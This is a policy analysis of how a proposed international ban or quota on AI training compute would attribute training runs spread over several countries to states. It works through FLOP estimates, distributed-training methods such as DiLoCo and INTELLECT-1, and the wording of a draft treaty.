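# Attributing a multi-country AI training run to states under an international compute limit

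## Compute limits and the states involved in a training run

An international compute limit is a treaty rule that would ban or restrict the training of AI models above a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have published several drafts, but no state has accepted one. Any such rule must account for training runs that span several countries. A company in one state can direct training on chips in two or three others, and the chips may have come from yet another state under an export license. Attributing the training to states means deciding which of them must count it against a limit and which, if any, has broken the agreement if the total exceeds the limit.

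### Measuring a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer feeds it data, which for a language model is text cut into short pieces called tokens. After each batch of data, the computer slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A training run is the whole computation that sets or changes one model's parameters, wherever its parts take place.

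The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip for AI hardware, performs at most 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, a plausible rate in practice, a thousand H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

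For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

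DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a well-documented design, is a convenient test of the formula. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13), or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. This is close to the 3.0×10^24 that *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) gives for a run on the same pattern. The formula should count only the parameters used for each token. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion would give about 6×10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too much.

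*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is also no agreed standard for what counts toward the total. Most published estimates cover only the final round of pre-training, the long first phase on general data. The European Union's AI Act adds later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A definition that counts all computation that changes the parameters falls between the two, since it includes fine-tuning but not data generation. The choice of definition alone can determine whether a run close to the limit is legal.

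### Why the proposals cap compute, and at what level

The drafters of a compute limit use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is much easier to regulate than capability because a developer cannot train without it, can estimate it before starting, and can have it checked afterwards.

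Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but AI chips are hard to copy or move. In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The chapter also explains that the limit has to be international because a developer can usually get around a local ban by changing location. If a treaty is badly written, a developer may be able to escape it in the same way by moving only a fifth of the run to another country.

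Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for a model's capability as algorithms improve. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a run just under a fixed limit would yield a stronger model each year. The article recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. The AI Act takes this approach, attaching duties to models above a threshold without forbidding them, while the treaty drafts would prohibit training runs above their limits.

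Proposed compute limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten), a July 2026 paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements, four of which include a numerical limit. The ban with the lowest threshold is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built around a coalition led by the United States and China. The other three proposals with numerical limits are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Aguirre's essay.

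| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Lighter control above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2×10^25. GPT-4 would have used twenty times the compute that the lowest ban allows and a fiftieth of what the highest allows. DeepSeek-V3 would violate the lowest ban but comply with the other three. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

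The choice of limit also affects how easily a developer could hide part of a run that crosses borders. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take most of a year even on 100,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their rated speed, and a share of such a run is hard to hide anywhere. A developer could divide a run of 10^24 FLOP among sites of a few hundred chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centers of about 10,000 H100s or more, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

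Their paper covers only technical feasibility. It leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty questions, which it concedes may become obstacles before the technical limits do. One of those questions is who is responsible for a run spread over several countries.

### A ban on large runs and a national quota

The strict limits in the table are all bans, and a ban applies to each training run individually. Under a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a state could host a thousand separate runs of 9×10^23 FLOP without breaking the ban, but a single run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP anywhere in the parties' territory would break it.

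A quota gives each state an allowance, say 10^26 FLOP a year, and every run counted against that state, however small, uses up part of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes a similar limit for individual actors, a budget of operations that resets at regular intervals. It distinguishes this from a cap on hardware, such as a ceiling of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which is enough for five H100s. A hardware cap limits how fast anyone can compute but not the total, since a developer can run the chips for longer.

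The closest any government has come to adopting a per-country compute limit was a cap on hardware. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most countries, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The United States set this rule for chips leaving its own territory, without the agreement of the importing states, and has since rescinded it.

Bans and quotas require attribution at different points. Under a ban, the first step is to establish that the pieces belong to one run and together exceed the threshold, which does not depend on whose run it is. Attribution is needed only afterwards, to determine which state should have stopped the run. Under a quota, no state's total can be calculated without a counting rule, which determines which state's limit a run, or a share of it, counts against. If the rule is vague, two states may both count the same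 operations, or each may leave them to the other, which is the mistake states have a motive to make.

No ban or quota of this kind is in force. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*), but neither report mentions a limit on training. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation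 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

### Four roles that can fall to four states

Export policy already has to deal with computing that involves several states. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, with new measures that also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In such a case, the chips fall under American export rules, the customer is Chinese, the data center is in a third country, and its operator may be from a fourth.

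The developer is the organization that decides what to train and directs the run. It chooses the model's size and the training data, so it can calculate the run's total compute before training starts. Others involved may see only part of the run. The developer's home state can require it to report the total, and can license or punish it, even when most of the chips are abroad.

The operator runs a data center, and may be neither the developer nor a local company. It knows who its customer is, how many hours the job runs and how much power the job draws, and it can stop the job. It has no particular reason to know what the same customer is doing at other sites.

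The host state is the state where a data center used in the run is located. Only its inspectors can enter the data center without permission. The exporting state decided earlier whether to license the sale of the chips and on what conditions. Once the chips are in place, its control over them depends on those conditions and on how much the buyer wants more chips.

A run normally has one developer. It can have any number of hosts, operators and exporters.

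### An example run

Suppose an international agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. States A, B and C are parties to the agreement, and State N is not. A company from State A trains one model using chips in three countries.

| Host state | Status | FLOP | Link to another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | party | 6×10^23 | none: the developer is a company of A |
| B | party | 3×10^23 | the data center's operator is from C |
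| N | non-party | 2×10^23 | the chips came from C under an export license |
| Total | | 1.1×10^24 | |

The run is 10 percent over the limit, but no state hosts more than 10^24 FLOP of it. State A hosts the most, at 60 percent of the threshold. A party that looks only at its own territory will therefore find a run within the limit.

Even when the parties, A and B, combine their figures, the total is 9×10^23 FLOP, which is still legal. The breach appears only when the work done in N is added, and the agreement doesn't require N to declare anything. N's share is also small enough that just under 200 H100s could do it in a month at 40 percent of their rated speed. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 such chips fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. The developer is the surest source for the full figure, so detecting the breach depends heavily on whether A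 asks its own company.

In distributed training, one organization coordinates a training run across distant data centers. Developers have already trained models this way. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that this makes counting compute by data center unreliable, because a run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. They expect the split to reduce efficiency somewhat, but argue that a state set on violating an agreement could easily afford it even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive.

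### Counting compute and holding a state responsible

If the parties establish the total, they can ask whose limit the 1.1×10^24 FLOP should count against and whether any state has broken its obligations. The run may count against one state's limit even if a different state, or none, has broken its obligations.

Counting compute toward a state means applying the agreement's own rule, and it implies no fault. If the parties had quotas instead of a ban, a rule based on location would count 3×10^23 FLOP toward B's quota, and B would have done nothing wrong if it stayed within that quota. Responsibility is a legal finding, governed by general international law where the agreement has no special rule. A state is responsible when an act that breaks its obligations is legally attributable to it, or when it failed to do something it had promised to do.

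In the example, a rule based on the developer would count the whole run against A, but A would be in breach only if the law treated the private developer's conduct as A's own, or if A had neglected a duty to prevent the run. The work in N can push the total over the threshold, but N never accepted the ban and so cannot have broken it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of promise. In its first article, each party undertakes not to develop superintelligence, which concerns the state's own conduct. Each party also "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions", which concerns what it lets others do. A state can keep the first promise and break the second by failing to stop others. If the ban on large runs used the same words, even C might bear some responsibility. It hosts none of the chips, so a rule based on location would not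 attribute any of the run to it. But its company runs the data center in B, and "jurisdictions" may cover that company.

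## Training runs that have used several data centers or continents

The example run assumes that one company can train one model on chips in three countries. Developers already do something close to this. Google and OpenAI have each trained models across several data centers, and in 2024 a start-up trained a model across three continents. Public sources describe in detail how such runs work but rarely identify the states that hosted them.

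### How several sites train one model

The adjustments that the chips calculate from a batch of data are together called the gradient. To spread this work over several sites, developers mostly use data parallelism, which repeats the same steps for every batch:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The developer divides the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
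3. Each site calculates a gradient from its own share of the data.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each site applies the averaged gradient to its copy, so all the copies are identical again.

The resulting model is practically the same as if one site had processed every batch whole, and so is the number of FLOP.

Distance causes trouble at the fourth step. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so after each batch the sites must exchange a file about as large as the model. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, considers an extreme case in which a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is trained over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days. With some 235,000 exchanges, the run would last about 5,000 years.

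A rich developer can build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 10 gigawatts of power, more than the largest US power plant can supply. The detailed design has 23 sites, all in the eastern United States, beside gas power plants with spare capacity and along 4,800 km of fiber. The run would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, fifty times the highest limit in the proposed bans.

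In this design, each batch takes just under five seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Distance is not an obstacle, since a signal covers the 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is a harder problem, because neighboring sites need links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers.

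The engineering would work equally well if the fiber crossed a land border. Crossing an ocean would be much harder, because this method would need the equivalent of thirty MAREA cables. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find the power, partly because each additional jurisdiction has its own permits and regulations.

### Merging the copies less often

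The cheaper solution is to communicate less. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. It lets each site train its copy alone for many batches before the sites merge their work. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe the procedure. At the start of a round, all M sites hold the same parameters, θ. Each site then adjusts its own copy for a fixed number of steps, typically up to 500, and the copies drift apart. At the end of the round, each site subtracts its new parameters from θ, and the sites average the differences:

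Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site then begins the next round from the new θ.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 0.50 and ends it at 0.46 in State A, 0.48 in State B and 0.42 in State N. The average change is a drop of about 0.047, so plain averaging would set the parameter to about 0.453. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so it may move the parameter further. Either way, N's work is mixed into a value that A and B will use in the next round, and nobody can take it out of the model afterward.

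With 500 steps between merges, the sites send 500 times less data. Distance matters less because even a slow merge takes up only a small part of a long round. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the machines computed for 38 minutes between merges. The median merge took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents. The chips were therefore computing 96 percent of the time in the first case and 83 percent in the second.

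Merging the copies only rarely can also weaken the model. Going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, according to research that Epoch AI cites. By that estimate, a run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP on eight copies would produce a model no better than one trained in a single place with about 7×10^23 FLOP. A compute limit would then restrict split runs more, because they would need more operations to produce an equally good model.

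Newer versions may have removed most of this penalty. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in fragments at staggered times while training continues, which avoids peaks in traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Google's researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once with conventional data parallelism and once with eight separate groups of chips. The conventional run averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, and the run with separate groups averaged 69.8 and 58.8. By the rule of thumb, each run took 3×10^22 FLOP, 3 percent of the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, so the result may not hold for much larger runs.

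Decoupled DiLoCo was designed mainly to cope with chip failures. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed without waiting for the others, so if one fails, the rest continue. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version.

In this design, learners can join and leave during a run. One experiment began with four learners and increased the number to sixteen for part of the training, so a state could host part of a run for only a few days. The syncer holds the master copy of the model but runs on ordinary processors, so it could be in a state with no AI chips. However, each learner regularly reports to the syncer how many tokens it has processed. A developer that kept those reports could calculate the FLOP performed at each site by multiplying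 the tokens processed there by six times the number of parameters.

An outsider would have more difficulty detecting such a run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a smaller job. A provider might notice a pattern in the traffic between its machines and those elsewhere. But the traffic shows little pattern when the machines communicate only once every 38 minutes, and the developer can vary the timing. Kryś, Sharma and Egan are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

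### Company runs

Kryś and colleagues also propose using "distributed training" only for runs under one coordinating organization, and "decentralized training" for runs on machines contributed by a community of independent participants. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead calls both kinds decentralized and separates "organizational" from "community-driven" projects, and Epoch AI applies "decentralized" to its plan for a single company's data centers.

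The best-known company runs are the least documented. According to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Kryś and colleagues also list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose data centers were an undisclosed distance apart. Epoch AI describes Gemini 2.5's training as split among nearby data center buildings. None of these accounts mentions training across a border, and only the Gemini 2.5 account gives a reason to rule it out.

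Microsoft's deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers are indirect evidence of larger ambitions. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, puts these deals at more than $10 billion. NVIDIA has trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, across two data centers about 1,000 km apart. Two sites that far apart could both be in the United States or could have several European countries between them, so the distance doesn't show whether the run was international.

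Google has been more open about a test of Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's April 2026 announcement of the method, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In separate simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 198.

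All four regions were in one country, so the run wasn't international. It shows that a company can train across a continent without laying special cables, and the same kind of link could connect data centers in different countries. The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens, but a model of this size would need about 14 trillion to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The clearest 2026 example of a company's training run crossing a border is the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, a model from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Reinforcement learning is a later phase of training in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts, and that Cursor's partner Fireworks AI operated that part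 of the system. In Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*, Federico Cassano of Cursor counted three and sometimes four clusters "around the world".

The clusters downloaded each new version of the model from ordinary cloud storage, as a small file containing only the changes, so they needed no direct connection to the cluster that updated the parameters. Fireworks AI sells this service, so it has an interest in advertising it, but its account agrees with Cursor's.

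Whether Composer 2 was an international training run depends on which operations count as training. Its remote clusters ran the model without changing its parameters. A rule that counts only operations that change parameters would treat this work as data generation and exclude it from the total. A broader rule, like the European Union's method of counting synthetic data, could include it. The difference can be large. In INTELLECT-2, a run of the same type conducted over the internet, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

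As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a frontier model pre-trained in more than one country. Since Google and OpenAI don't publish the locations of their sites, the lack of a record is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

### Runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 is the best-documented run that certainly crossed borders. The start-up Prime Intellect organized the run, which lasted from October 10 to November 22, 2024, and used machines in five countries in North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty independent providers contributed compute. The run started with four nodes, each a server with eight H100s, and peaked at 14 nodes, or 112 chips. The connections between nodes carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second.

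Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6×10^22 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure. This is 6 percent of the lowest proposed threshold for a ban.

An estimate based on the hardware would have been about two and a half times too high. It would have assumed that all 112 chips worked for the full 42 days at 37 percent of their rated speed, performing about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. In fact, nodes joined and left throughout the run, and on one occasion four out of twelve dropped out together and Prime Intellect had to resume from a saved copy. A host state that declared only the peak number of chips on its territory would overstate its share in the same way.

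The model scored poorly for its size, but this is weak evidence about the training method, because Epoch AI judged its overall ability to be similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model trained with about the same compute at around the same time.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet as of December 2025 used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times less than the largest company runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Compute had been growing about twentyfold a year for internet runs and fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

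Epoch AI doubts that these networks will catch up this decade, because they lack hardware, not bandwidth. It compares them with Folding@home, a protein simulation project that is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training run used. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin, whose equipment Epoch AI values at $30 billion, might reach 3×10^27 FLOP.

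For a treaty, however, the important comparison is between these runs and the compute limit. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was Templar, which was then training the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B at an effective 9×10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days and 10^25 in a little over four months, but would need 35 years to reach 10^27. Training over the internet could therefore already exceed the strictest proposed limit, but is unlikely to reach the two most permissive ones soon.

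### Who supplied, hosted and directed the compute

| Run | Where | Crossed a border? | Compute supplied by | Directed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (several versions) | several data centers; nearby buildings for 2.5 | undisclosed | Google | Google |
| GPT-4.5 | several data centers | undisclosed | not fully disclosed | OpenAI |
| Nemotron-4 340B | two data centers, 1,000 km apart | not established | not established | NVIDIA |
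| Decoupled DiLoCo test | four US regions | no | Google | Google |
| Composer 2 | US and Europe | yes, for generating attempts | Fireworks AI, for that part | Cursor |
| INTELLECT-1 | five countries | yes | 30 providers | Prime Intellect |

The developer is easy to identify in every case, even for INTELLECT-1, which used decentralized compute. Prime Intellect still directed the run centrally. It chose the model and the data, wrote the software and connected all the machines to one private network. Each node sent a signal to a central record every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. Prime Intellect could therefore tell which machines were taking part at almost any moment. Kryś and colleagues found that no training system had yet become fully decentralized, although some of the start-ups are aiming for it.

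The compute providers for INTELLECT-1 are harder to identify. Jaghouar and colleagues thank companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, but also contributors listed only under names like "@skre_0" and "washout_segment_0b". The run had 30 providers but used no more than eight data centers, so many of the providers were probably renting machines in someone else's building. A host state could identify the building and its operator and still not know who had contributed the compute.

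Composer 2 has a shorter chain of companies, in which Cursor directed the run and Fireworks AI operated the remote part. If Fireworks AI rented its machines from a cloud company, the chain from developer to host state would include a third firm. The location "Europe" also does not identify the host state.

For the largest runs, data center operators may be the most practical source of this information. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver the compute for a frontier model, even if the work is split between sites. Cloud companies also keep records of who rents large amounts of compute. This would help to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP. It would help less with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size needs only a few hundred H100s at each of several sites, and far more than a dozen companies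 have that many.

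## Linking a run to a state by location, developer or control

To count a run against a state's limit, or to decide which state should have stopped it, a treaty needs a fact that links the run to that state. Five facts could provide this link: where the chips are located, where the developer comes from, where the operator comes from, who owns the chips, and who actually directs the work.

General international law doesn't settle whether a run should be linked to a state by location, developer or control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, set out two principles that matter for data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both can apply to one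 data center, so several states may have a valid claim to regulate it, though a state with a valid claim may be unable to enforce its rules there.

The choice of link considerably changes the result for the example run. The table covers the case where local companies operate the sites in A and N and every operator owns its chips. Figures are in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| Link | A | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
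| Location of the chips | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer's nationality | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator's nationality | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Ownership of the chips | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Actual direction | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Location

A rule based on location requires the address of each data center and the number of FLOP it performed for the run. The address is easy to check because a data center stays in place for years and inspectors can visit it. The FLOP figure is harder to establish if the same building serves many customers.

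The weakness of linking a run to its location is that the host state may have had no part in the decision to train. If a company from state A rents a cluster in state B for a month, B's government may never have heard of the model. The developer can also change which state the run is attributed to by renting elsewhere.

### The developer's nationality

Applying a rule based on the developer requires knowing the developer's identity and nationality and the run's total compute, which the developer knows. The rule counts the compute used in N because it attributes the run according to the developer's nationality, not the location of the chips.

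However, a company can change its nationality more easily than it can move a data center. It may be registered in one state, have its headquarters in another and have a parent company in a third, so the treaty must specify which of these determines its nationality. If it is registration, A's company could set up a subsidiary in N, have it sign the rental contracts and name it as the developer. The whole run would then count against N, which has no limit. If it is the parent's headquarters, the subsidiary makes no difference, but the treaty needs a test for when one company controls another. A joint venture owned equally by companies from A and B has no single home state under that test.

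The developer rule is no use when a developer from a non-party rents chips in a party state. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts chip sales to non-parties, but they note in their commentary that non-parties could still rent chips in party states through the cloud, under monitoring.

The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem of company nationality by using the market as the link. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is established and wherever the chips are. The Act adds duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and splitting a run between countries doesn't reduce its total compute. A company that wants European customers could therefore not avoid these duties by using a subsidiary in N.

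A company that offers its model only outside the EU has no duties as a provider under the EU AI Act, however large the training run. A treaty that bans large runs also has to apply before there is a model to sell. The Act's provider rule would therefore suit a treaty about releasing models better than one about training them.

### The operator's nationality

A rule based on the operator requires the name and nationality of the company running each data center. Apart from ownership, it is the only link in the table that leads to C. This could be useful because C can order its company to stop the job in B.

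Foreign operators are common. Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with existing and planned investments of $360 billion. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity about data centers, supercomputers and government cloud projects, then checked the underlying sources by hand. They finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, and used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

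| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies outside China | 10% | 11% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

US companies thus operated relatively few of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. By value, they operated 56 percent of the projects reported to involve AI. Richardson and colleagues combined the 48 percent with an industry estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They concluded that the US government could have a legal claim over about 76 percent of global capacity, because that capacity is either in the United States or operated by US companies.

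The 48 percent figure is rough. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. If that part resembled the rest, the US share would be about 75 percent, but it may well be different. The researchers started from a list of ten American, twelve Chinese and only four other well-known companies, so they may have missed small local operators more often. China also publishes little about its data centers. Investment is an imperfect proxy for computing capacity because construction costs differ between countries, and some planned projects may never open.

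Even so, the data suggest that a data center in B run by a company from C is an ordinary case. A large part of the compute in other countries would count against the United States under an operator rule, but none of it would under a location rule.

An operator rule is harder to apply when several companies share one data center, as they probably did in the INTELLECT-1 run. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud company and Humain, which belongs to the Saudi state investment fund, plan to make up to 50 megawatts of capacity available in Saudi Arabia by 2028. To apply the rule there, the parties would need to know which of the two companies ran the machines used for a given job.

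### Ownership and actual direction

Establishing who owns the chips requires purchase records and leases. Ownership is a weak link to a training run because an owner may know nothing about how a customer uses the chips. If an investment fund from A bought the chips in B and leased them to the operator from C, an ownership rule would move 3×10^23 FLOP from C to A, although the training had not changed. C's export license for the chips in N doesn't make C their owner.

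The draft treaty would separate the ownership of chips from their location. According to the commentary, owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into larger monitored data centers, but could keep using them remotely. Ownership is more useful for deciding who must register chips than for attributing a training run to a state.

A rule based on actual direction would link the run to the people who chose the model and the data, control the master copy of the parameters, and can start or stop the run. In the example, this rule identifies the same company as the developer rule. If the company registered a subsidiary in N as the developer while its engineers in A continued to make every decision, the developer rule would identify the subsidiary, but the direction rule would still identify the parent company.

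A link based on who directs the run is the hardest to evade with contracts, but also the hardest to prove. The evidence is in the developer's messages, access logs and code, which a foreign government can rarely obtain without help from the developer or its home state. Direction may also be divided between partners in a joint venture, where one might choose the data and the other the model's design, with each able to veto the final run. Whether a government itself directed the company is a separate legal question with its own tests.

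### Which states Article IV would reach

The draft treaty doesn't name any of these links. In Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct runs above 10^24 FLOP itself and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs" above that limit. Article II defines seventeen terms, but not "jurisdiction", "entity" or "conduct".

"Training run" is defined as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, with no reference to location. The three sites in the example keep merging their work into one set of parameters, so the natural reading is that they carry out a single run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP, including N's part. A developer could argue that each site runs its own process between merges, but if that argument were accepted, almost any run could escape the limit.

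The result for each state then depends on two undefined terms, "jurisdiction" and "conduct". A state's jurisdiction may cover companies that operate on its territory, companies that have its nationality, or both groups. "Conduct" may mean only directing the run, or it may include performing part of the computation for someone else.

| "Within its jurisdiction" covers | If "conduct" means directing | If "conduct" includes computing |
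|---|---|---|
| companies on the state's territory | A | A and B |
| companies of the state's nationality | A | A and C |
| both | A | A, B and C |

Article IV applies to A on every reading. It applies to B only if the data center's operator "conducts" the run by performing 3×10^23 FLOP of it, and to C only if nationality counts as well. If C's company runs the data center through a subsidiary registered in B, the article may apply to B instead of C on the nationality reading.

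Other articles support different readings of "jurisdiction". The phrase "borders and jurisdictions" in Article I suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. Article V requires each party to ensure that chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. There, "jurisdiction" most naturally means territory.

Article VIII, which bans some AI research, is more explicit. It forbids parties to assist such research by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing chips. In the commentary's example, a company in one jurisdiction has an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third, and each state must prevent the activity within its own jurisdiction. Article IV has no such list, so B could argue that the omission was deliberate and that hosting part of a run is therefore not "conducting" it. Adding the same list to Article IV would settle the question.

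The reading that covers all three parties best fits the treaty's purpose, but the wording doesn't require that reading. Scher and colleagues write that they are not well versed in international law and expect experts to revise the text, so small differences in wording are weak evidence of what they intended.

Two other provisions could apply to B or C more directly. A party that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and this duty isn't restricted to runs within the party's jurisdiction. B would have this duty as soon as it discovered the run, though it could stop only the work on its own territory.

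Article IV also sets a smaller limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is any training after pre-training. In the example, the sites work at the same time, but if A's site completed the pre-training and B's site then fine-tuned the model with 3×10^23 FLOP, B's part would be a separate run at three times the post-training limit. The commentary explains that this limit is meant for models that existed before the treaty, but the article itself doesn't say so.

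### One training facility and one chip cluster

The draft allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility" approve them in writing. The singular "facility" fits a run in one building. In the example, inspectors in A could see a job of 6×10^23 FLOP and inspectors in B one of 3×10^23, and both jobs would appear eligible for approval.

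However, the inspectors would also have all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, which the party must submit before a run starts. Code for a distributed run has to include instructions for merging the copies, so an inspector who read it should notice that other sites were involved. The singular wording is a bigger problem for a run that stays below the banned level but has a site in N, which the inspectors have no right to enter.

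The draft's definition of a chip cluster is better suited to distributed training. A "covered chip cluster" has more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and its chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last test has no minimum bandwidth or maximum distance.

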